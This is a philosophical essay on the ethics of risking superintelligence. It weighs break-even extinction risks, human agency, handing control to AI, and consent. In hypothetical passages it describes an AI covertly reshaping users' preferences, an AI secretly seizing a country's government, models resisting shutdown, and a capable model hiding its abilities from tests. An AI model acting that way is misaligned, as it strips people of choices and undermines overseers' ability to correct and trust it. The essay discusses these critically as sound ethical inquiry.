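Small nudges can have such a large effect because random influences mostly cancel out. After 10,000 random pushes, the total is typically about 100 times the size of one push. If 10,000 nudges, each 1/200 the size of a push, all go the same way, they add up to 50 times the size of one push, half the typical random total. Once an option is ahead, the AI also recommends it more often, so its lead grows.

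The person in this simulation gets more reward than she did without the AI. She is better off by her own changed standards, although three of her four options have in effect disappeared. The political philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued similarly that prisoners don't become free by learning not to want to leave.

In the simulation, every recommendation makes an option more attractive and nothing pushes the other way. Real people get bored, listen to friends and sometimes do the opposite of what they are told. The simulation therefore shows how a weak but steady influence could narrow people's choices, but it doesn't support Mitelut and colleagues' stronger claim that advanced AI will almost inevitably have this effect. When they limited how far the AI could change the value of an option, the choices survived, a result they admit is trivial. They want AI systems to protect people's future options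 as a separate goal and propose a formula for measuring those options.

Teachers and friends also change what people want, often for the better, so influence alone can't be the problem. A more reasonable test is whether the person can still choose differently, and whether she would be content with her new wishes if she knew how she came to have them. Mitelut and colleagues concede in a footnote that an AI that chose people's goals for them might be safer and better for their well-being than one that served the goals they chose themselves.

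### The case for handing over control

People already hand over important decisions to pilots, surgeons and pension funds. Doing so is a use of agency, and it leaves them more time for decisions they care about. If an AI could govern much better than politicians do, insisting on human government would cause avoidable deaths, and people who die early lose their agency too. A parent whose child has malaria might readily give up her vote for a cure, and it would be hard to argue that she was wrong.

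Many people also have little control to lose. A woman who spends hours a day fetching water and can't vote out her government might gain far more choice over her own life from a benevolent AI, without giving up any political power. Even in a democracy, a single vote among millions almost never decides anything. People can therefore lose collective control while gaining a lot of personal freedom, and an argument is incomplete without both.

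But a passenger can change airlines, and a patient can ask for another surgeon. After three generations of AI government, there might be nobody left who knew how to run a water system or draft a budget, so people would be unable to use their right to take back control. Dictators also grow old and need other people to carry out their orders, while an AI might do neither. The woman with no political power today would still lose the chance that her grandchildren will have some.

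It therefore makes sense to treat reversible and permanent handovers very differently. Letting an AI run hospitals for ten years could bring most of the health benefits while giving up little control, provided people keep the skills and legal power to end the arrangement. The choice is harder when people can get the benefits only by giving up control permanently. Some people would accept that trade and others wouldn't, which raises the question of whether either group may decide for the other.

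### Putting human control first

Several prominent statements in 2026 favored human control. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman write that "AI should maximize human empowerment". They see this as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes their commitment that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. Altman and Brockman add that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. Their commitment therefore seems to exclude rule by a kind AI as well as a cruel one.

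In the break-even formula, this commitment ranks a prosperous future without human control below the present course. But an actual launch would carry only a chance of losing control, and the commitment doesn't specify how large a chance would be acceptable. Someone could sincerely agree with Altman and Brockman and still launch at a risk of 1% or 20%.

In practice, they propose that AI companies agree on limits and have safeguards in place before each step up, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The limits could loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improved. In a short commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, the education writer Stephen Downes (2026) calls this a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". That criticism is too harsh if an outside body decides when the limits move, but fair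 if the companies decide for themselves.

Altman had discussed the same danger with the New York Times on 18 November. According to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026), he said control could pass to AI by accident or by design. He and Brockman agree that handing control to AI would be a "terrible idea", though they differ about the risks and safeguards.

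In September, Microsoft published a 37-page draft code of conduct that it intends to guide the development of its AI models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, described it to Reuters as a constitution of sorts for future models (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*). THE Journal, an education technology magazine, reported that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. In an earlier essay, *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI), Suleyman favours systems that work on particular problems within limits over an "unbounded" AI with a high degree of autonomy.

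Rules like these would help against an AI that resists its operators. They would do much less about the decline that Kulveit and colleagues describe, because people could become too dependent on the models to shut them down, even if every model would accept shutdown. They also wouldn't stop an obedient model from gradually changing what its users want.

Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), to protecting the human person in the age of AI, Newsweek reported. Concern for each person requires more than having some human in charge, since a government or company could keep perfect control of a superintelligence and use it to rule everyone else. OpenAI says in *built for broad benefit* that it doesn't want power concentrated among a few companies, governments or individuals. If that happened anyway, humans would still control AI, but most people would be in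 Nora's position, however generous their rulers were.

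## Can agency and meaning be added to the calculation?

A consequentialist can agree that people need worthwhile things to do and some control over their future, and still see no problem for expected value. If those things matter, she can give them a weight and add them to health and wealth. Bostrom's model of longer lives can already include them, because it multiplies each year of life by how good that year is.

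### How much can lost agency subtract?

Bostrom expects life after a successful launch to be better than life now, but his formula also covers the case where it is worse. Suppose AI lets people live another 1,400 years on average instead of 40, but they lose so much control over their lives and societies that each year is only half as good. The break-even risk then falls from 97% to 94%. The table shows the break-even risk for larger losses, for a smaller gain in years, and for a person who discounts the future at 3% a year. "None" means that launching would be a mistake even if success were guaranteed.

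| Quality of life after launch | 1,400 years left | 60 years left | 1,400 years left, 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as now | 97% | 33% | 44% |
| Two-thirds as good | 96% | 0% | 16% |
| Half as good | 94% | None | None |
| A tenth as good | 71% | None | None |
| One thirty-fifth as good | 0% | None | None |

Length matters so much in the first column because a life 35 times as long makes up for any loss of quality smaller than 35-fold. Health economists usually score a year in full health as 1 and death as 0. On that scale, a completely safe launch would stop being worthwhile only if a healthy year without agency were worth less than 0.03, barely better than being dead. Hardly anyone who worries about agency would rate such a year that low. Billions of people have lived without political freedom, and most of them clearly thought their lives worth living.

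A critic who agrees to put a weight on agency therefore seems to lose the argument, but the other columns show that this happens only because of the extra centuries. If AI adds only 20 years, a one-third loss of quality cancels the benefit. With 3% discounting, a loss of about 44% does. On the "full cup" view, where years after 70 add little, the average person in Bostrom's model gains almost nothing, because she is in her early thirties with 40 years left and will reach 70 anyway. Any loss of quality would then make the launch a mistake.

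Bostrom's allowance for the diminishing value of extra years helps the critic very little. With γ = 0.26 and no discounting, halving the quality of life lowers the break-even risk only from 93% to 88%. The break-even risk still doesn't reach zero until quality falls to one thirty-fifth of its original level.

The formula also requires the quality weights to be positive. If someone thinks life under permanent AI rule would be worse than no life at all, her weight is negative, and each extra century makes the launch worse.

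### When agency counts only if losing it kills people

Growiec and Prettner mention agency, but their model has no quality weight for it. They list the loss of agency and purpose among the side effects that rapid growth could have, together with the loss of social ties and the suffering of people who live under AI rule. In the mathematics, all these side effects do the same thing, which is to raise the yearly risk of human extinction. Welfare at time t is

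e^(−ρt) · u(C) · M(t)

where C is consumption, M(t) is the probability that humanity is still alive, and ρ is the discount rate. People who have lost all their agency but go on consuming therefore count as fully well off until the day they die.

Elsewhere in the paper, Growiec and Prettner put permanent disempowerment in the same category as extinction. Neither of the paper's two treatments covers the most interesting possibility, that a comfortable but powerless population is worse off than a free one but still better off than if it had died out.

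Making every future year 20% less valuable lowers expected welfare by the same amount as a 20% risk of immediate extinction, but the two problems need different remedies. Research that stopped AI from killing people would remove the risk of extinction without giving people back a say in how their society runs.

Growiec and Prettner explain why it is dangerous to leave something out of an AI's objective. Suppose people need two goods, but an AI maximises only one of them. If the other takes resources to provide, the AI will provide as little of it as possible. Their examples include fresh water and oxygen, but the argument applies equally to agency. An AI that maximised their welfare function would have no reason to leave people any decision that slowed growth, unless taking it away might kill them.

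### A formula for agency

Mitelut and colleagues try to measure agency directly. They define a person's agency as the total value of the goals open to her:

F = f(g₁) + f(g₂) + … + f(gₖ)

Each g is a goal that would be good for her, and f(g) depends on how much the goal would contribute to her well-being and whether she is able to achieve it. The definition follows the capabilities approach of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, which holds that people's well-being depends on what they are able to do as well as what they achieve. By this definition, a woman who is free to travel but stays at home has more agency than one whom the law keeps at home, even if they live identical and equally happy lives. Measuring only their consumption would miss this difference.

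The formula less clearly captures the danger that Mitelut and colleagues describe. In their simulation, an AI gradually influenced a person until she almost always chose the same one of four options, though she could still have taken any of the others. If f measures how good the options really are for her and whether she could take them, her agency hasn't changed. If f instead measures how much she values them, the AI can increase her agency by changing what she wants.

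Adding up goals also lets a large gain in one make up for the complete loss of another. Suppose a person has three goals worth 10 each, and an AI takes one away while raising another to 25. Her total rises from 30 to 35. To prevent this, Mitelut and colleagues multiply the value of any goal that has become less valuable by a penalty factor, ζ. But the penalty shrinks as the loss grows and disappears when the loss is complete. With ζ = ½, a goal that slips from 10 to 9 counts as only 4.5, but the goal the AI took away is worth zero with or without the penalty, so her total remains 35.

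One could repair this by multiplying each loss before subtracting it. If every point lost counts double, taking the goal away means a loss of 20 and a gain of 15, so the AI shouldn't do it. But the AI should still take the goal away for a gain of 21, and a heavier penalty would only raise the gain required.

A further version of the formula adds up the agency of everyone an action affects. Mitelut and colleagues then tell the AI to maximise ordinary reward plus agency. They insist that agency must not be a regular objective that an AI can trade against others, but adding it to reward allows that trade, at a rate they don't specify. They also expect AI systems to take over more and more of the evaluating from people, who can't foresee the effects of very complex actions. An AI would then decide which of a person's goals were worth protecting.

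Mitelut and colleagues say that agency includes "non-domination", by which they mean having several valuable goals to choose from. That is weaker than Pettit's idea of freedom. If an AI ruler gave people thousands of good options and could be relied on never to withdraw them, F would be very high, even though people would have those options only with its permission.

### Other ways to combine goods

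Many philosophers hold an objective-list theory of welfare, on which several things are good for a person whether or not she wants or enjoys them. Brown quotes the philosopher Peter Railton's list of things that are good in themselves, which includes happiness, knowledge, purposeful activity, autonomy, solidarity, respect and beauty. It would also serve as a list of what is good for a person. A theory like this can explain why a contented person might be missing something, but it may also conflict with her own view of what is good for her. For example, someone who has never wanted any part in politics will count as worse off when she loses her vote.

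A list also needs a rule for combining its items. Suppose comfort and agency are both worth 1 today, and a successful launch would raise comfort to 10 but reduce agency to 0.2. Extinction would reduce both to 0. Depending on the rule, the launch could justify a very large risk of extinction or no risk at all.

| Rule | Value of success, if the present is worth 1 | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|
| Average the two goods | 5.1 | 80% |
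| Multiply them | 2 | 50% |
| Threshold: average them, but count the future as worthless if agency is below 0.5 | 0 | None |
| Lexical priority: compare agency first, and comfort only to break ties | Below the present | None |
| Incomparability: rank futures only if one is at least as good on both goods | Neither better nor worse | No answer |

Multiplying makes each good more valuable when there is more of the other, which seems right for comfort and freedom. Brown cites the philosopher G. E. Moore's warning that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts. But multiplying also implies that a future with no agency is worth nothing, however happy its people are.

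A threshold protects a minimum of agency and allows trade-offs above it, but it also makes the future's value jump suddenly at that minimum. In the example, raising agency from 0.49 to 0.5 would take the future from worthless to more than five times as good as the present, and it is hard to believe that such a small change matters so much.

### Lexical priority and small probabilities

Lexical priority works like alphabetical order, in which the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Stuart Mill held a similar view about pleasure, that no amount of bodily pleasure could be as good as enough intellectual pleasure. If agency has this kind of priority, no amount of wealth or extra life can make up for losing it.

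Giving agency strict priority causes problems when its loss is only possible. Suppose a ten-year pause would reduce the chance of permanently losing control from 10% to 9.999999%. Suppose also that AI would have saved most of the roughly 620 million people who will die in those ten years. Someone who gives agency strict priority must still choose the pause. She must also prefer near-certain misery with a one-in-a-billion chance of self-government to near-certain happiness with no chance of it. *Deontological decision theory* (Barrington 2022) describes a view with a similar result, called the Preposterous Conclusion, on which near-certain hell for any number of people is better than near-certain heaven.

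Huemer (2010) argues in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* that every way of handling these probabilities has a serious problem. If the priority applies only when the loss is certain, it almost never applies. If it applies at any probability, it becomes absurdly demanding, because nearly everything we do has some tiny chance of contributing to a disaster. If it applies only above a limit, two actions can each be permissible when doing both is not. With a limit of 5%, for example, someone could launch two AI systems that each carry a 4% risk, although together they carry a risk of almost 8%.

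A finite penalty doesn't solve this either. Many people think a good cause can justify a small risk of violating a duty but never a large one. Barrington explains that it is hard to find values that produce this pattern, because if some benefit justifies a risk of one in a million, a benefit a hundred thousand times as large should justify a risk of one in ten. *Moral priorities under risk* (2020) argues that lexical theories can still give satisfactory guidance in risky situations. But any such theory has to abandon von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity condition, and with it the ordinary break-even risk.

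### Values without an exchange rate

There may be no amount of comfort that equals a given amount of agency. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone who must choose between staying in a democracy, where she is at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither without thinking them equally good. An extra $100 for staying would decide the matter if the two were exactly equal for her, but it probably wouldn't.

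A standard objection is that such a person can trade her way into a loss. She gives up the democracy with the $100 bonus for the secure country, since she prefers neither to the other. Then she swaps the secure country for the democracy without the bonus. Each swap seems permissible, but she ends up $100 poorer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply with a rule from recent work in decision theory: never accept an option that is worse than one you have already turned down. Following it, she would refuse the second swap. A society that gave up self-government for abundance could follow the same rule, but only if later generations remembered what earlier ones had given up.

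Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that a rational person doesn't have to maximise expected utility. They add that for many utility functions, finding the best action would take an impossible amount of computation. Nearly any behaviour, even doing nothing, maximises some utility function, so the theory by itself doesn't show which aims are worth having. In their alternative account of how people choose, a person judges each option separately by each of her values, trades the values off where she can, and leaves options unranked where she can't.

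People often have exchange rates for limited purposes. A hospital manager can reasonably use quality-adjusted life years to compare two treatments for arthritis without committing herself to any view about how many such years self-government is worth. Bostrom's quality weights come from decisions like hers, which are very different from decisions about the future of humanity.

The calculation can still be useful when some outcomes are incomparable. Suppose a person can say only that a successful launch would be worth between 2 and 10, where the present is worth 1 and extinction 0. Her break-even risk of extinction is then between 50% and 90%, so she can still say that building is better at a risk of 30% and worse at 95%. But if she thinks success might be worth as little as 0.9, because people would lose so much agency, she can't say whether building is better or worse at any risk below 90%.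 The main drawback of incomparability is that, although it accurately describes a hard choice, governments and companies will act anyway, and they will decide on some basis other than the comparison of values.

### Can any moral rule become a ranking?

Even if no weighted sum works, consequentialists can reply that they need only a ranking of outcomes, which can take almost any form. Some philosophers therefore try to rewrite other moral theories as rankings, a project known as consequentialising. Brown quotes the philosopher James Dreier's method, which is to count whatever features of an action are relevant under a theory as part of its consequences. If the theory forbids breaking promises, a broken promise becomes a bad consequence. Portmore (2007), in *Consequentializing moral theories*, argues that any plausible theory can be rewritten this way.

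The simplest way to add agency to the calculation faces the problem of Abe, who could prevent two broken promises only by breaking his own. Nozick used the term "utilitarianism of rights" for a theory that aims for the fewest violations overall, and contrasted it with treating rights as constraints. An AI that followed the utilitarianism of rights would secretly take control of one country to stop two others from losing their self-government, while a constraint would forbid this. Mitelut and colleagues propose a formula for groups that has no such constraint, since it allows an AI to reduce one person's options if this adds enough to other people's.

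According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers such as Sen reply that each person may rank outcomes differently. Other consequentialists have used two rankings at once to explain how an act can be permitted but not required. Suppose you have two painkillers and need both, while two strangers in equal pain need only one each. Giving the pills away would relieve more pain, but most people think you may keep them. One theory the encyclopedia describes permits an act unless some alternative is better on both of two rankings, one that counts only what is good for others and one that gives your own interests ten times the usual weight. You may then keep the pills or give them away. A similar theory could permit people to go on governing themselves when an AI would do it better, without requiring them to.

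A philosopher can reproduce many moral theories exactly by ranking the outcome of every permitted act above the outcome of every forbidden one. But she has to know which acts are permitted before she can build the ranking, so she can't use it to find out. Conversely, the encyclopedia points out that a utilitarian theory becomes a Kantian one if we say that an act respects humanity exactly when it produces the most happiness. So being able to rewrite a theory as a ranking is no evidence that only outcomes matter. The rewriting can still be useful. The philosopher Seth Lazar uses it to work out what duties require when people don't know all the facts, which is always the case with AI.

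Brown proves that some theories resist the treatment altogether. He takes consequentialism to mean that an act is right exactly when its outcome is best on a single complete ranking, and shows that this is equivalent to three conditions:

- Agent neutrality: which outcomes it is right to choose doesn't depend on who is choosing.
- No dilemmas: at least one option is always right.
- Dominance: if x is right and y is wrong when both are available, y is never right in any other choice that includes x.

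Nozick's constraints violate agent neutrality. If you violate someone's rights in one outcome and I do so in another, I must choose the outcome where you do it, and you must choose the one where I do. If a theory has several absolute prohibitions, a dilemma arises when every available act breaks one of them. Dreier responds that theories which allow dilemmas aren't plausible anyway, but this doesn't answer the problem with constraints, because many people accept constraints.

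A theory that requires only a good enough result can violate dominance. Suppose an option is right if it produces at least 80% of the best available welfare. With options worth 120, 100 and 80, the cut-off is 96, so the option worth 80 is wrong. If an option worth 60 replaces the one worth 120, the cut-off falls to 80 and the option worth 80 becomes right, even though the option worth 100 is still available. Incomparable values have the same effect. The woman choosing between two countries may pick either. If someone then offers her the democracy with a $100 bonus, choosing the democracy without the bonus becomes a mistake, while choosing the secure country remains permissible.

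Rankings that differ from person to person, like Sen's, don't satisfy Brown's definition either. If we combined them into one ranking of outcomes for each person, it wouldu include comparisons between an outcome for one person and an outcome for another. Nobody has to choose between those, so we could rearrange them however we liked without changing what anyone ought to do. Many rankings would therefore fit the theory equally well, and none would be the single good that everyone should maximise. Brown grants that philosophers use the word "consequentialism" in several ways, and someone who defines it more loosely can keep the label. But the break-even formula needs one set of values for everybody, so someone who thinks of agency partly as a constraint will need a separate rule for what people may do to one another, and it will have to cover risks as well as certain harms.

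## May a few people take this risk for everyone?

Most people care whether those exposed to a danger agreed to it, and a rule about risk would have to specify when their agreement is necessary. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) begins with an example in which you are in the back seat of a taxi with your two closest relatives when the bridge ahead starts to lift for a ship. You say no when the driver asks whether he should try to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carries a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car.

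Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, who was then deciding whether OpenAI should release its model GPT-5. Häggström thinks Altman should show more restraint than the driver, because nobody knows the probability that a new AI model will cause a catastrophe, far more is at stake, and the driver at least asked his passengers.

The missing permission clearly does. The size of the stakes is less decisive, because the possible benefit grows too. For a passenger with 40 years left, a 1% risk of death reduces life expectancy by about 146 days, or 42,000 times the five minutes she would save. She should refuse even if all she cares about is time. In Bostrom's model, the same 1% risk comes with a gain of more than 1,300 years. In Häggström's defence, a single product like GPT-5 was not going to cure ageing, so its release offered only a small part of that gain.

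OpenAI released GPT-5 the day after the date on Häggström's paper, and the world survived. That doesn't settle whether the decision was right, just as a safe landing wouldn't vindicate the driver. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes a view on which recklessly endangering someone may violate that person's rights even if no harm results. Häggström cites the first nuclear test, in July 1945, as a precedent. Three physicists examined whether such an explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. They thought it very unlikely, but their report ended by calling further work "highly desirable". The test went ahead despite the remaining doubt.

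### A 2% risk, taken again and again

In *Should GPT exist?* (February 2023), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. It is the break-even risk for a gamble whose prize is knowledge. Aaronson confessed that his own "might be as high as 0.02".

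Häggström presents the 2% as a limit on acceptable risk for AI development in general, and says Aaronson defends it by hoping that AI will protect us from other dangers. Aaronson does express that hope, but he defined the 2% as the risk he would accept in exchange for knowledge alone. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson says some readers also mistook the number for a forecast. He then gave a forecast, also about 2%, for the chance that the AI race plays a central part in human extinction. He thought the race was at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity.

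Häggström warns against applying a Faust parameter to each new model separately. If 2% is acceptable for GPT-5, it is presumably acceptable for GPT-6, and for every release from Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. If the risks are independent, humanity survives n releases with probability 0.98ⁿ:

0.98³⁴ ≈ 0.503 and 0.98³⁵ ≈ 0.493

After 35 releases, extinction is more likely than survival. To keep the total risk across all 35 at 2%, each release could carry a risk of only about one in 1,700.

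The risks may not be independent. If every company uses the same training method, and that method is either safe or fatal, the total risk could stay close to 2% however many models they release. But each new model is usually more capable than the last, so surviving thirty of them is weak evidence about the thirty-first. And no company is responsible for tracking the total risk.

Häggström accepts that some risks are small enough to ignore. He would ignore a chance of 10⁻³⁰, since crossing a street probably has a greater chance of setting off a global catastrophe, much as a wrong turn in Sarajevo helped to start the First World War. At one in a million, the expected number of deaths is 8,000, which he considers a great many for one product. Still, he hesitates to base a prohibition on a tiny probability multiplied by an enormous loss. He won't name his own Faust parameter, but he says it is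 far below the present risk, which he puts well into double-digit percentages. He thinks developers must show that the risk is small before they release a model, but he doubts that they can do so with current tests, because no finite set of tests covers every situation and a capable model might hide its abilities.

### Why the patient's choice doesn't scale up

Doctors need a patient's consent before they operate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* points out that this lets one person with no medical training veto a treatment that many expert physicians want to give her. Bostrom's comparison between superintelligence and bypass surgery gets some of its appeal from the consent rule, because we picture a patient who hears the odds and decides for herself.

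The rule is hard to apply to a danger that everyone shares. Häggström cites a dilemma described by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. If every affected person gets a veto, a single objector can stop a railway or a power station, and most large projects become impossible. If people don't get a veto, some will bear a risk they didn't agree to, and Hansson thinks we shouldn't call that informed consent. He also objects that informed consent asks people to accept or refuse a finished proposal, when they ought to help work out the alternatives. With AI, people asked to vote yes or no on what a company has already built might prefer a slower programme, or narrow systems for medical research.

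A closer medical comparison would be a ward where one operation treats every patient at once. Some patients are dying and want it today, while others are young and would rather wait for a better surgeon. Whatever the hospital does, it overrides somebody. In ordinary surgery, a patient who refuses bears the consequences herself, but on this ward, if her refusal could stop the operation, it would also decide what happens to the dying patients.

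Häggström therefore gives up on individual vetoes and asks for democratic consent. That would require well-informed voters and elections in which AI risk is central to the campaigns. He saw neither in 2025. In his reply to Bostrom, he says the minimum is consent from a solid majority of the world's population.

This standard is hard to meet. The United States has about 4% of the world's people, so even a president who won an election by promising superintelligence would have a mandate from very few of those at risk. Nor can a majority consent on behalf of the minority. Citizens who lose a vote about a tax or a motorway usually have to put up with the result, partly because they can try to reverse it at the next election, but nobody could reverse extinction.

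Democracies usually let officials manage smaller dangers without a public vote on each one. The Centre for Future Generations' *Establishing AI risk thresholds* found that government agencies commonly set the acceptable level of risk in nuclear energy, aviation, food and pharmaceuticals, weighing it against the technology's benefits. An AI regulator could work the same way, but it would answer only to one country's voters for a risk to people in every country.

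Aaronson asks in return who gave earlier entrepreneurs the right to unleash the printing press, cars and the internet, and what right anyone has now to take AI away from the people who want it. Nobody held a world vote on cars, but the people who built them didn't think cars might wipe out humanity. By contrast, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10% to 25% in a 2023 interview that Häggström cites.

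### What could justify a risk to the person who bears it?

In *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the blogger Nicholas Decker says he thinks opposing advanced AI on non-consequentialist grounds would be hypocritical. He argues that we endanger other people whenever we drive to work or pass on the flu, so it can't always be wrong to put someone's life at risk. Anyone who then argues about the size of the risk has, in his words, "acceded to consequentialism".

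That last step doesn't follow, because someone can care about the size of a risk and also about who chose it and who benefits. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hansson proposed in 2003 that we may expose a person to a risk only as part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Driving could pass this test. Other drivers endanger you, but you may drive too, and ambulances and food reach you by road. A private AI launch looks much worse, since a handful of people endanger everyone and nothing guarantees the rest a share of the benefits. A treaty that promised everyone the new medicine would help, provided the risk was low enough to leave each person better off.

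If people have a right not to be harmed, Nozick asked in 1974, how small must the probability of harm be before imposing it no longer violates that right? One answer is to permit risky acts as long as whoever commits them pays for any damage. Nozick objected that people would live in fear, and those who were never hurt would get no compensation for it. Money also can't make up for every injury, and it can't compensate the dead.

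These objections are especially serious for AI. After extinction, nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation, so a company would have to compensate people for the risk in advance. At the value Jones puts on a life, paying every American for a 1% risk would cost about $34 trillion, more than the country's annual GDP.

But Nozick also thought that when we forbid someone to do something merely because it might harm others, we owe her compensation if the ban puts her at a disadvantage. His example was a person with epilepsy who is banned from driving. By similar reasoning, a society that postpones AI for everyone's safety may owe compensation to the people who will die waiting, such as much more funding for ordinary medical research.

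Contractualists, who judge conduct by rules that nobody could reasonably reject, disagree about whether to assess a person's complaint by her prospects beforehand or by how things turn out for her. The philosopher Johann Frick, who defends looking at prospects, imagines a virus that will kill a million children unless we vaccinate them. One vaccine would save them all but leave each with a paralysed leg. The other would give each child a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying. Frick thinks we should use the riskier vaccine because it gives every child better prospects. Yet about 1,000 children would then die, and we could object on their behalf that a paralysed leg would have been a far smaller burden for the others to bear.

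If we judge the risk of AI by each person's prospects, everyone has their own break-even risk. It may be very high for a 75-year-old who will get the medicine, and it is zero for one who won't. One reasonable objection is enough to rule out a launch, so the limit is the break-even risk of the people who stand to gain least. To meet this standard, a developer would have to arrange to share the benefits widely before launching, while it still had a reason to bargain.

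Judging by results usually leads to more caution, because it gives weight to the few people who lose. But extinction leaves no survivors, so nobody can complain that she died for their benefit. Many contractualists also want to compare only the most serious individual complaints, without adding them up. Some child will certainly die next year of a disease that AI might have cured, while a launch carries only a chance of killing children. If numbers don't matter and the complaints are equally serious, the certain death of one child could outweigh a 20% chance that every child dies, which is very hard to accept. A principle designed to protect a few people from the many seems to need some way to account for the number of deaths when everyone might die.

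### Killing people and letting them die

A contractualist could reply that these complaints aren't equally serious. A launch that goes wrong kills people, whereas waiting only fails to save them, and most people think killing is much worse. The 62 million deaths a year that Bostrom cites come mainly from disease and old age, and the people who favour waiting didn't cause them.

A simple count shows how much this distinction could matter. Suppose another year of safety work lowers the risk that a launch kills all eight billion of us by Δ, and that a launch now would have saved all 62 million people who die during that year. If killing one person is as bad as failing to save w people, waiting is better when

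w · 8 billion · Δ > 62 million

For waiting to be worthwhile, the year's work must lower the risk by about 0.8 percentage points if w = 1, or 0.08 points if w = 10. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a constraint that permits killing one innocent person only to save 1,000 or more. At that ratio, w = 1,000, waiting is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by 0.001 points. Counting later generations would strengthen the case for waiting.

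But some people who favour waiting may do more than let others die. A researcher who declines to build a dangerous system only lets them die, while a government that stops other people from building one is more like a man who holds back a lifeguard. He would need a very good reason, and a real chance that this lifeguard would drown everyone on the beach would be one.

The distinction also works best when one person would die for another's benefit. Surgeons may risk killing a patient because she stands to gain and has agreed to the risk. An AI launch would endanger largely the same people it might save, so it would resemble surgery quite closely if they had agreed to it.

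Decker thinks the contrast matters less than it seems, because everyone will die anyway and extinction is "simply the shuffling up of deaths." But the same could be said of any murder, since the victim would have died eventually.

### Can a prohibition be absolute when nobody is certain?

People who reject these arguments because they believe killing innocent people is always wrong, whatever good it does, still need to set a limit on how likely an act may be to kill someone. Without one, their rule would forbid nearly everything. A value with lexical priority needs a similar limit. In 2006 the philosophers Frank Jackson and Michael Smith published a case, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that poses a problem for any such limit.

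Two skiers on separate paths are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. You can save each group only by shooting the skier above it. You believe you may kill a murderer to protect his victims but may never kill someone who doesn't know what he is doing, and you can't tell which kind either skier is.

Suppose you may shoot a skier as long as the chance that he is innocent is below 5%, and there are two skiers, each with a 3% chance of being innocent. You may then shoot either one. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is 1 − 0.97², or 5.9%, so it seems you may not shoot both. If we applied the limit to each shot separately, it would allow you to shoot both skiers with two bullets but forbid you to shoot both with one, even though the result would be exactly the same.

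Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008) reply that the limit should apply to each possible victim separately. Neither skier has more than a 3% chance of being wrongfully killed by you, so you may shoot both. Critics answer that this would let you expose any number of people to a risk just below the limit, even if some of them were bound to die. They add that the original puzzle returns when several acts endanger the same person.

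A series of AI launches is a case of that kind. Each launch endangers everyone, so 35 launches with a 2% risk each expose every person to a 51% risk in total, even though each launch is within a 5% limit. We could apply the limit to the whole series, but then a careful company whose launch carries a 0.1% risk might have to stop because reckless rivals had already used up the allowance. It is also unclear why a danger that everyone has survived should count against the next launch. But if past dangers don't count, the limit never stops the series. A regulator can avoid much of this problem by planning for the total risk from the start, which no single company can do.

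### When the stakes are high enough

Most people who believe in moral constraints don't think they are absolute. They would allow someone to break a promise to save a life, and perhaps to kill one person to save a million. Greaves and MacAskill build on this thought in their stakes-sensitivity argument. They claim that when the difference between a good and a bad result is large enough, other moral considerations tend to become minor by comparison, and people ought to choose one of the best options. If AI could save billions of lives, the lack of consent might seem to be one of those minor considerations.

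Greaves and MacAskill are mainly concerned with choices such as where to give money, which seldom violate anyone's rights. Showing that high stakes permit someone to endanger billions of people takes a further argument. High stakes also don't determine which option is best. In Binder's model, when future generations count and other dangers are small, the best choice is to wait until the risk has fallen to around 1%, so respect for consent and concern for the future would often favour the same choice. They conflict more sharply if we count only people alive now, who might gain from a launch at a much higher risk.

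An emergency would be different. If an asteroid were about to destroy the Earth and only an untested AI could deflect it, a company that launched it without asking would have a strong defence, because there would be no time to ask and almost everyone would say yes. Someone who expects AI to cure every disease may reply that we are already in an emergency, because 62 million people would die during a year of campaigning. But nobody has a superintelligence ready to launch, so the public could hold its debate while researchers continue their work.

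### What people say when someone asks them

Decker believes that people alive today would accept some risk of death in exchange for immortality. Surveys give reasons to doubt this, although none of them included immortality as a possible benefit.

The most relevant survey comes from Australia. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, reports that half of 933 respondents wouldn't accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. In Bostrom's simplest model, the extra 20 years alone would justify a risk of 33%. Four in five respondents would support a ten-year delay in advanced AI to reduce the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would support even a 50-year delay.

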